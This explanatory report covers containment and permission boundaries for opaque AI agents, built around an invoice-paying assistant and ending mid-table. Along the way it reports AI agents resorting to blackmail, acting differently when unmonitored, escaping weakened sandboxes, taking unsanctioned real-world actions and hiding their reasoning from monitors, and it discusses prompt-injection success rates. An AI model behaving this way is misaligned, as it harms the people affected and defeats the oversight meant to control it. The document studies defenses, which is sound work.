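# Containment and Permission Boundaries for Opaque AI Systems in Open Environments

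## Opaque systems, open environments and what a boundary is

Containment is technical enforcement that keeps an AI system's actions and effects inside a set limit, whatever the system tries. A permission boundary is an outer limit that no later grant of permission can exceed. Both matter more now that companies let AI systems send messages, run code and spend money. Even the engineers who train these systems cannot reliably predict from their internals what they will do in a new situation. Institutions have long had a similar problem with their staff. A shop owner cannot read a cashier's mind, so he keeps only a small amount of cash in the till. The proposal is to limit AI systems from outside in a similar way.

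### A bill-paying assistant

Suppose a company hands its supplier invoices to an AI assistant. The assistant reads the invoices that arrive by email, checks the suppliers on the web and pays them from a company account. To do this work it can touch:

- a mailbox, to which anybody who knows the address can write;
- the web, through a browser;
- the company's supplier records, with their purchase orders and bank details;
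- a bank account, from which it can send payments;
- the computer it runs on, with whatever files and login keys are stored there.

Products much like this are on sale. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes software that extracts data from invoices, matches them against purchase orders, makes the payments and asks a person when a decision falls outside preset limits. In October 2026, the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which AI agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' web portals (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). In November, *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit* (O'Bannon, 2026) covered an agent from the finance company Aion that pays bills, follows up on invoices and prepares reports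 for closing the books.

The items on the list look alarming only in combination. A fraudster can email the mailbox to say that a supplier has changed banks and put up a web page that confirms it, and the assistant could then pay the fraudster from the account it can use. Because it can read the records and browse the web, it could also copy the suppliers' bank details into a form on a stranger's website. A human clerk has the same access and sometimes falls for the same fraud. The company would like to know beforehand how the assistant will respond to such an email, but it cannot find out by looking inside the assistant.

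### Why nobody can read the system

The program behind such an assistant is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations. It turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by its parameters (numbers adjusted during training), passes the results through simple functions and repeats the process. Anyone who has the file can read every parameter. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that one could in theory print every step of the computation. Søgaard still considers large networks opaque, meaning that experts cannot in general tell by inspection why a given input leads to a given output.

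To find the cause of opacity, Søgaard takes a model that people agree is transparent, adds one property of neural networks to it, and asks whether people can still understand it. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, stays readable when its inputs are continuous quantities such as height, when its rules are nonlinear, and when one of its variables is a compound of others, as mass is of volume and density. But nobody can follow a tree with a million nested rules. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model opaque in this sense, but admits to having no proof that size is the only cause. It is also hard to explain how the parameters got their values. Søgaard traces this separate problem to training on small batches of data, where the order of the batches affects the result.

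Opacity that comes from size is hard to undo. Some methods remove 95% of a network's parameters with only a small loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network of a million, and large language models have tens or hundreds of billions. A shorter approximation is easier to understand but less faithful to the original. For the company with the assistant, the approximation could leave out the details that decide an unusual case.

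Secrecy and lack of training can also keep an outsider from understanding a system, but they have other remedies. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, distinguishes technical complexity from a literacy gap, where a trained person could understand the system but the people it affects cannot, and from deliberate secrecy. The example is nH Predict, an AI tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients should have coverage for care after a hospital stay. The company fought for years to limit disclosure, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over internal documents. An expert can explain a system to people who lack training, and a court can order disclosure, but neither helps much with the bill-paying assistant. Even if its maker published every parameter and the company using it hired the best-trained reader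 available, that reader still could not predict what the assistant would do with an unusual new invoice.

Cofone, a professor of law, also warns against making too much of technical opacity. A system that is hard to explain fully is still open to scrutiny, since its makers can disclose its error rates and how they tested it. This is true of the assistant, which the company can run on a thousand old invoices to count its mistakes. The count is good evidence about invoices that resemble the old ones but weaker evidence about others, because agents' competence is uneven in ways that are hard to anticipate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, describes this as "jaggedness", researchers' term for how an agent may match or beat people at one task and fail badly at another. It also describes an agent that identified its goal correctly and then pursued it through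 blackmail, and cites research in which agents behaved differently when they did not expect anyone to be monitoring them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the same prompt can yield different outputs, because the model picks its output partly at random. Even for a single invoice, then, running the same test twice may not establish how the assistant will handle it.

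An opaque system is one whose behavior in new situations nobody can reliably predict by inspecting its internals. People fit this definition too, yet companies hire them as bookkeepers. Søgaard thinks people fit it better than neural networks do, because the computations in a human brain are inaccessible as well as too complex to follow.

### The parts of a boundary

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a loop in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls a tool, receives the result, and calls another until it judges the task done. Nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out a scale of generality, from highly specialized agents to ones that shift between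 domains. The bill-paying assistant is hard to place on this scale. Its job is narrow, but the model inside it may well be a general one that can also write programs or compose a persuasive letter, so the job description is a poor guide to what the assistant could do.

The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, here the company. A permission is a rule that allows one kind of action on one kind of resource under stated conditions, such as "The assistant may pay suppliers on the approved list, up to $2,000 per invoice, from the operating account." The assistant's authority is everything it may reach and bring about, and it can be larger than anyone intended when they wrote the permissions one by one. For example, if the assistant may also edit the approved list, the rule about approved suppliers restricts very little, because the assistant can add suppliers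 and then pay them.

For an AI assistant that pays invoices, one permission boundary is a ceiling of $10,000 a day that still holds after a hurried manager raises the limit per invoice. Whether the ceiling amounts to containment depends on what enforces it. An instruction to stay under $10,000 is a request, which the assistant will probably follow. If the bank's computer rejects any payment that would take the day's total over $10,000, the ceiling holds regardless of the assistant's reasoning.

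An open environment is a setting, such as the internet, whose contents, participants and effects the agent's operator does not control. The mailbox and the web are open, but the supplier records are not, as long as only the company's own staff can change them. Strangers decide what the assistant reads, so no set of test invoices can cover everything that will arrive. The assistant's actions also have effects in places where the company cannot reverse them. Once money has reached an account at another bank, for example, getting it back depends on other people. An opaque system in a closed setting would be less worrying, because its operator could at least list the inputs and undo the outputs.

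### Four ways to make an agent safer

Someone who wants to make the assistant safer can shape what it tends to do, try to understand its internals, monitor its work, or limit what it is able to do. This report is about the last approach. The others matter here mainly because of the risk they fail to remove.

Shaping covers training, written instructions and filters on what the model reads. *How we contain Claude across products*, a 2026 account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports figures on prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and around 5 to 6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. The second figure is more relevant to the bill-paying assistant,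 since anybody can write to its mailbox as often as they like. Christodorescu and colleagues point out more generally that if a check correctly denied 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker could look for the other 1%. Training a model never to do something gives a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs the model receives.

Interpretability research aims to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. It has made progress but cannot yet predict that behavior well enough for a company to trust the model with a bank account.

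Watching means that a person or another program reviews the agent's actions and can stop them. Its effectiveness depends on the reviewer. Anthropic reports that an automated reviewer in Claude Code, its programming agent, catches roughly 83% of actions that overstep the agent's task, before those actions take effect. That rate is useful for preventing file deletions but poor for preventing irreversible payments.

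Limits do not depend on a judgment about the agent's reasons. Anthropic gives the example of login credentials. If they never enter the sandbox (an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files, networks and other programs), nothing in the sandbox can leak them. The person who sets the limit does not have to predict whether a leak would come from a careless user, an outside attacker or a model that found an unexpected route to its goal.

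A limit also blocks useful actions. Anthropic says that in its most tightly isolated product, the possible damage is low, but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do. A limit also doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones within it. For example, a $2,000 ceiling allows a false $900 invoice as easily as a true one. In practice, operators combine the approaches. They can watch less closely when limits are tight, and have to rely more on the model's training when they cannot impose tight limits. Researchers also classify the methods differently. Christodorescu and colleagues divide defenses into model, system and user levels, and place both human approvals and the narrowing of permissions at the user level.

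### From shared computers to agents with accounts

Limits of this kind were already needed in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people worked at once on a single time-sharing computer, each from a separate terminal, and had to be kept out of one another's files. The developers of one such system, Multics, put unusual effort into security. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer published an article in 1974 with five design principles drawn from experience with Multics, and expanded it with Michael Schroeder a year later. The expanded article, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight principles. Saltzer and Schroeder offered principles instead of a method because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and in tests on many different systems users had always managed to write programs that accessed information they had no right to.

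Two of the eight principles matter most for agents. One is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate unequal authority with an airline, where a reservation agent may book and cancel seats but may not print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. For the bill-paying assistant, least privilege would mean access to the supplier records but not to the payroll.

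Complete mediation requires every protected action to pass a check. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers tend to forget it, and they are skeptical of systems that save time by reusing the stored result of an earlier check. Suppose the company removes a supplier from its approved list at noon. If the payment system relies on a result stored that morning, when the supplier passed, the assistant can still pay it in the afternoon. Without complete mediation, an agent can bypass the limits set under least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings of where a design might have trouble, and did not regard any of them as absolute.

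Their vocabulary differs from the present one in a way that can mislead. Their glossary defines a principal as the entity that holds the authorizations, which for the assistant would be its own login and not the company it serves. They also describe a problem that closely fits the assistant, "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. But a borrowed program in 1975 had a fixed text that somebody could in principle inspect line by line. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent in effect writes many programs as it goes, so there is no fixed program to analyze before deciding what it may do.

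Philosophers approached containment by asking whether people could safely keep a machine far more intelligent than themselves in a "box", cut off from the world. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the version that looked most manageable, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. According to the summary in LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, they considered physical isolation, which questions would be safe to ask, and whether the oracle could manipulate the people who read its answers. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In informal discussion, the usual objection to any proposal for a box was that nobody can box something smarter than themselves.

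Both sides of that debate pictured a system whose keepers wanted it sealed. The agents of 2026 have accounts, browsers and mailboxes because their operators want the work done, and some agents have since crossed the limits that remained. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. It divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the amount of damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with each new ability and grant of access. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do too much damage to be released.

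## The argument for limiting actions without understanding the system

Anthropic's division of risk into likelihood and damage suggests a way to deal with opacity. How likely the bill-paying assistant is to misbehave depends on its internals, which nobody can read well enough. How much damage it can do depends largely on what the company has connected it to, and people built those connections and can inspect them. The argument for limiting actions runs as follows:

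1. Nobody can reliably tell from the assistant's internals what it will do with an unfamiliar invoice.
2. The assistant affects the world only through an interface, namely the tools that send its emails, load its web pages and submit its payments. Programmers wrote these tools as ordinary software, so other programmers can read them, list what they allow and test them.
3. If every effect passes through the interface, and the interface refuses whatever the permissions do not cover, the assistant cannot cause more harm than its permitted actions could cause at their worst.
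4. The company can therefore limit its loss without knowing what the assistant will do.

The argument concerns the worst outcome that the assistant's permitted actions could produce, alone or combined, regardless of why the assistant might do harm. This is the assistant's reachable harm, and the company has to work it out before it knows what it has limited.

The argument's main difficulty is its condition that every effect passes through the interface. The assistant's weekly summary is also an effect. If a manager reads in it that a supplier is threatening to sue, and pays the supplier from the manager's own login, the payment bypasses every check on the assistant. Even checking every message has limits, because a harmful message can read exactly like a harmless one. The claim that people can check the interface is easier to defend. The payment tool is far shorter than a neural network,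 but it can still have bugs or be set up incorrectly.

### Designs for systems nobody can read

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, makes an early version of the argument for highly capable AI systems. He assumes that AI systems can rapidly improve other AI systems, that their content and mechanisms are "effectively opaque", and that nobody has a full solution to the dangers of a superintelligent agent. He also assumes that commercial and other pressures ensure people will use the systems anyway. He looks for ways to make that use less risky without first understanding how the systems work.

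Most of the proposed measures restrict information. Developers would have a powerful AI system produce the smallest system, measured by minimum description length (MDL), that can still learn well. Such a learner would probably lack vocabulary, history and plans about the outside world, because these take up space and do not help with learning in general. As Drexler writes, "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded," so nobody would have to find a dangerous plan inside the system to remove it. People would then teach copies of the learner narrow subjects from material they had audited, a step Drexler calls knowledge metering. They would start each task from the same saved state, so that copies carried nothing over from one task to the next. Tasks and answers would pass through fixed interfaces in a specialist notation, such as engineering specifications, and developers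 could combine the specialized copies much as an engineering firm combines its departments.

Starting the bill-paying assistant from a saved state would help the company, because a lie in Monday's email could not influence Friday's payments as long as the assistant kept no notes elsewhere. Knowledge metering would be much harder to apply, because the assistant probably runs on a general model trained on a large part of the web and has a browser for the rest. Drexler admits it may be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world. He also concedes that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. And he assumes that developers can apply the controls before a system becomes a dangerous agent, if necessary by going back to an earlier version.

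In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recommend outside limits, although they doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea and expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They take their control measures from older branches of engineering, including least privilege, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset threshold. They also argue against relying on the model's own judgment, because it often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. The case for limits therefore does not depend on a particular forecast of AI's future, though confidence that the limits will hold still depends on one.

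In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) objects to the premise that some systems are beyond understanding, which on his view is often an excuse. People can understand a system through what its designers meant it to do and how they built it, or through its inputs, outputs and results. An operator who deploys a system has judged it fit for that use, and others can demand the grounds for that judgment. Kroll calls deploying a system without such grounds malpractice.

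Yet much of what Kroll recommends fits the argument for limits. Kroll grants that knowing a system's precise mechanism is often unnecessary, just as people do not know how other people make decisions. Kroll also points to safety-critical engineering, where designers begin with invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the matching surface on the plane, so designers fit several actuators in case one fails. "Payments never exceed $10,000 a day" is also an invariant. Kroll's objection does expose a gap, though. A company that has capped its loss may still be paying the wrong suppliers every week. The cap is no evidence that the assistant is fit to pay bills, so the company still has to test for that. Kroll also relies on software having a specific purpose to test against, which was a safer assumption in 2018 than it is for a general model used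 to pay invoices.

### A bound on the loss

The argument can also take the form of an inequality. Let H stand for the worst loss that a set of actions could cause, and q for the chance that the boundary fails at some point during the period in question. Then:

expected loss ≤ (1 − q) · H(permitted) + q · H(everything)

If the boundary holds, which has probability 1 − q, the loss is at most the worst that permitted actions could cause. If it fails, the loss is at most the worst that the assistant could cause with no boundary. Weighting each worst case by its probability gives the right-hand side. The true expected loss will usually be much lower, since the assistant spends most of its time paying real bills. The company needs a value for q to do this calculation, but it doesn't need to estimate the assistant's honesty or competence.

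Suppose the company's bank enforces the ceiling of $10,000 a day. A bookkeeper reviews the payments every second evening and would switch the assistant off at the first false one, so the worst permitted loss is $20,000. The company has $10 million in its accounts and, to keep things simple, counts only its own money. It puts the chance that the boundary fails within a year at 1%, to cover a flaw in the ceiling, an error in setting it up, or the assistant getting hold of the finance director's login. The bound is then 0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000, or $119,800. Boundary failure accounts for $100,000 of that, about five-sixths. The same calculation for other values of q gives:

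| Chance that the boundary fails (q) | Part from permitted actions | Part from boundary failure | Bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $19,980 | $10,000 | $29,980 |
| 1% | $19,800 | $100,000 | $119,800 |
| 5% | $19,000 | $500,000 | $519,000 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,018,000 |

With these amounts, boundary failure accounts for most of the bound once q exceeds about 0.2%. Halving q would lower the bound by $49,900, while halving the daily ceiling would lower it by only $9,900 and delay some legitimate payments. The company could do better still by reducing what the assistant could reach after a failure, as the shop owner does by keeping little cash in the till. If it moved all but $200,000 to a second bank and kept that bank's login away from every machine the assistant can access, the bound would fall to $21,800. That figure assumes the separation between the banks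 never fails, but it is also a boundary and has its own probability of failure.

An average can also mislead a company that has only one set of accounts. A 1% chance of losing $10 million adds $100,000 to the expected loss, but the company would either lose nothing or go bankrupt. In an open environment, $10 million is probably too low for H(everything), because the assistant could also harm suppliers, their banks and strangers. Nobody has a good way to estimate an upper limit on the total.

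### Changing the system and keeping the rules

The first part of the bound assumes that a working boundary gives the same protection whatever system it surrounds. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested something close to this in a simulated mining settlement, Copperhollow. They replaced or damaged the minds of its inhabitants and left its rules unchanged.

In this part of the study, five inhabitants have standing duties such as drawing water, digging ore and hauling it. Every act they attempt goes to a ledger that no inhabitant can rewrite. Software compares the act with the actual state of the simulated world, then either accepts it into the settlement's history or refuses it and states a reason. The beliefs of the inhabitant make no difference to the outcome. Before the experiments, Marsden and colleagues named five properties that should survive any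 change of mind:

- the settlement has one accepted history;
- the ledger refuses every invalid act and gives a reason;
- an inhabitant's duties can be recovered from the ledger alone;
- the ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice;
- the ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The original inhabitants are fixed programs without a language model. In one experiment, the researchers removed the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs. The inhabitants' stored beliefs grew from about 800 to 44,000, and their average number of accepted acts per simulated week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. In another, the researchers killed the programs mid-task and restarted them, and the programs recovered their duties from the ledger. The researchers also replaced all five programs with a DeepSeek language model, which had 321 to 429 acts accepted in a quiet week,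 compared with 16 to 18 for the original programs. Finally, they planted a false claim about a nonexistent load of ore. Inhabitants set to trust the source tried to act on the claim throughout the week, about 900 times per run, while those set to distrust it never tried. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. The five properties held in every run of every experiment.

The 5,455 refusals are good evidence that this ledger stops false beliefs from becoming accepted facts, but weak evidence about how it would perform against a clever opponent. The original programs could not react to a refusal, so they repeated the same invalid act and never looked for another route. The language model was more capable but tested the rules less. All 2,581 of its claims to have finished a duty were true, so the check on false claims had none to reject. When two inhabitants needed the same reserved resource,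 the model gave up after one to three refusals, while the original programs tried about 40 times. Marsden and colleagues separate properties that were tested by relevant attempts from those that held without such a test, and they note that no agent in the study had any incentive to get around the rules. The study also used only one simulated world and, for most conditions, only three runs.

The researchers wrote the ledger to refuse invalid acts, so one could object that the result is true by design. They answer that people also design databases to stay consistent, but still need to test whether they do so under load. That seems right for the loads they applied. For the bill-paying assistant, the study supports the idea that a company could switch to another model and keep the same $20,000 limit, provided the boundary holds. It does not estimate q for an assistant that is trying to get past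 the boundary.

It also shows that rules can fail unnoticed. In a separate set of experiments, the researchers kept the inhabitants the same and changed how a tribunal decides why parts of the mine collapsed. One rule recorded the reading that an alarm had replaced, so that examiners looked more closely when an alarm had jumped overnight. The tribunal blamed an innocent inhabitant in 4 of 107 cases of sabotage with the rule, and in 44 without it. When the researchers made the record unreliable, false blame rose about tenfold, yet the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, and one of the indicators meant to track how well it was working improved. The fault was visible only in the records of the mechanism that used the alarm readings. A company could make a similar mistake if it watched only the daily totals of payments made and refused, because these might look normal for months after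 a software update had broken the check on new suppliers.

### Why the chance of failure depends on the system

The bound is independent of the assistant's internals only if q is a fixed number, such as the chance that a lock is faulty. But an AI system can try to get past its boundary, so q depends partly on the system itself. Leaving out failures that involve no attempt, such as an outsider stealing a login, q is roughly the chance that the assistant ever attempts something outside its boundary multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The first chance depends on the assistant's training and on what people write to it, and the second depends on its skill and the strength of the boundary.

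Some evidence on attempts comes from tests in which Anthropic placed its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the rates at which the models used files or credentials from outside the sandbox were:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
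| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Because the sandbox was weak, getting past it presumably took little skill, so these rates probably reflect restraint more than ability. The rate for Mythos 5 was about twelve times the rate for Mythos 5.2, a later version in the same model line. A company that had connected Mythos 5 to its accounts would therefore have had a much less restrained assistant than one that waited for Mythos 5.2, even with identical permissions. The drop is encouraging about training, but the next version could be worse, which is a reason not to make a boundary depend on the current model's restraint.

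Different kinds of restraint do not always improve together, even within a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, but it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the report. For the bill-paying assistant, resistance to injected instructions is probably more useful than refusing malicious requests, because most of the danger comes from messages in the mailbox. A company whose own employees might misuse the assistant would have to weigh the two differently.

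Models have also become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities already published by others, and Pogorelec reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in scans of Mozilla's Firefox browser. A sandbox is also software, so a model that finds more flaws in a browser may well find more in its sandbox.

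The two trends can cancel out. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's q of 1% came from a 39% chance of an attempt and a 2.6% chance that it succeeds. If a new version lowers the chance of an attempt to 3.1% and nothing else changes, q falls to about 0.08% and the bound to about $27,900. If the new version is also ten times as likely to succeed when it tries, q returns to about 0.8% and the bound to about $99,000. No company could estimate these numbers with confidence. The sandbox rates come from scenarios Anthropic designed, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in an accounts department.

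The tests may also understate the problem. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. There is also some evidence from real networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access switched on.

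A model may need almost no skill to get past a boundary that was set up incorrectly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) records that, after disclosures of this kind, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. If the developer has to revise its estimate after the fact, a customer's estimate of 1% deserves little trust.

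### How much of the internals people can read

Since q depends on the assistant, even a company that relies on limits would benefit from a better view of the assistant's internals. Amodei argued for such research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, as chief executive of Anthropic. He argued that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and that many of the dangers come from not knowing what has grown. Deception is especially hard to detect from outward behavior, because a deceptive system would behave well when it expected scrutiny. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that could find tendencies to lie or seek power before a system's release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

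This hope rested on real but partial progress. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized Claude model using sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to separate a model's tangled activity into distinct concepts. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. In another experiment, one team deliberately put a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

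Amodei also observed that operators keep AI out of many high-stakes financial settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behavior, and expected interpretability to narrow the range of possible errors. A payment ceiling limits how much money an error can lose but does not narrow that range. This is enough for some purposes, but it does not help a lender that uses AI to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation for each decision. The decision itself can do harm, and the lender can block it at the interface only by no longer using the system.

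A month later, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott, argued that researchers should expect much less from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its individual neurons and the circuits they form. An advanced model fills terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it unlikely that anyone could reduce it to an explanation short enough for a person to use. A summary would leave out the rare cases, which are often where the risk lies. They also point to the field's poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to trace the neurons behind one task, and those neurons performed worse when the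 format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

In this commentary, Hendrycks and Hiscott favor a different way of looking inside the system, representation engineering, rather than permissions and sandboxes. Representation engineering works with patterns of activity across many neurons and tries to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. It might lower the chance that an assistant attempts a theft, which would reduce q, but it does not limit the loss if the assistant attempts one anyway. Their criticism therefore supports the premise that nobody can read the internals reliably, but not the rest of the argument for limits.

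Some researchers think that premise is too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers have misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Cammarata says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but offers this account as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the prospects for reading a model's internals are much better than Hendrycks and Hiscott believed. Knowing what most neurons respond to would still not be enough by itself to predict which of two bank accounts an assistant will pay.

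Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both become less ambitious about fully explaining neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (December 2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems on which it could make measurable progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, which proved difficult, and now puts more weight on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

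These tools are improving from month to month. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It discards noisy parts of the data and, in their tests, more reliably finds the intermediate ideas in the model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. A monitor of this type might one day detect that the bill-paying assistant represents an invoice as fraudulent while preparing to pay it, and the company could then hold the payment. Such a monitor could work inside a boundary or possibly replace parts of it. At present it would miss some cases, and the ceiling at the bank would have to cover them.

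Companies often watch an agent by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but this record may become less informative as models improve. That possibility is one reason Anthropic changed its priorities and researchers want tools that read internal activity. It also strengthens the case for limits. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. After an upgrade, a company may therefore see fewer signs of trouble in its assistant's written reasoning, even if the assistant causes just as much trouble as before.

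## How permissions are defined, granted and passed on

The company limits the bill-paying assistant by writing permissions. Suppose it starts over with one rule: "The assistant may pay suppliers on the approved list, up to $5,000 per payment, for invoices dated this month." The rule has no effect until it reaches a computer that can refuse a payment, and much can go wrong between then and the end of the month, when it should stop applying.

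### One permission from writing to revocation

A company's finance director sets its policy on automated payments, and a finance manager asks an AI assistant to pay this month's invoices. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), calls the manager's request a grant because it passes some of the manager's own authority to the assistant, under stated conditions and within the company's policy. An approval is narrower, because it confirms one sensitive action or extends an existing grant.

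Having a tool is different from having permission to use it. An assistant may be able to call a payment tool even when nobody has authorized a payment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of several frameworks for building agents, found that by default the frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not check whether each call is authorized.

The rule applies to "the assistant", so the bank must be able to recognize the assistant. If the assistant logs in as the manager, the bank sees a person who may pay up to $50,000, so it cannot apply a rule about automated payments. The bank's records will also show the manager making every payment. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and a narrowly defined role can read or change sensitive data beyond what anyone intended.

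A separate identity can cause problems when several people share the assistant. Suppose the assistant can read every supplier contract, and a junior clerk who isn't allowed to see them asks for a summary of one. If the records system checks only the assistant's identity, the clerk gets the summary. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf like this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to pass the user's identity along with each tool call, because otherwise every call runs with the agent's permissions.

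A system can connect identities to rights through access lists or capabilities. An access list stays with the resource. The bank account has a list of who may pay from it, and the bank checks each requester against that list. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder a right, as a theater ticket does. Lists make it easy to see who has access and to remove somebody, while capabilities make it easy to pass on a small part of a right. For example, the assistant could give a helper program a token for one payment without anybody editing a list. Capabilities also help against confused deputies, because the records system could require the clerk's own token for the contract. But a thief can use a stolen token, and canceling it is difficult if nobody knows where the copies are.

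Many of the tokens that agents use today resemble capabilities but carry far too much authority. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets one application access a person's account on another without learning the password. In *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, Cao, Meng and colleagues note that Zoom receives a token with broad access to a user's data when it connects to Google Calendar. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant with an older type of GitHub token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access, but it needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues of one repository.

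Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a stolen token, and nobody has to remember to cancel them. GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. Another precaution is to keep the user's real credentials away from the agent. In the MiniScope system (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives only a token for the current session. Software between the agent and the service checks each call and attaches the real credentials if the call is allowed.

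Even a quick revocation may come too late because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, its effect depends on how far an action has progressed. If the manager withdraws the grant at noon, the assistant cannot start another payment, but a payment it submitted at 11:59 may still go through, and the assistant keeps whatever it has already read. A more common problem is that nobody withdraws the permission at all. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. An assistant that still has last month's permission to make payments can pass every check while having more authority than it needs.

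### What remains when limits overlap

The manager, the company and the task each allow some set of actions. The assistant's effective authority is the intersection of the three, meaning the actions that all of them allow:

effective authority = A(principal) ∩ A(organization) ∩ A(task)

In the example, the manager may make payments of up to $50,000. Company policy caps automated payments at $5,000 each and restricts them to listed suppliers. The task covers invoices dated this month.

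| Proposed payment | Manager's authority | Company policy | Task | Result |
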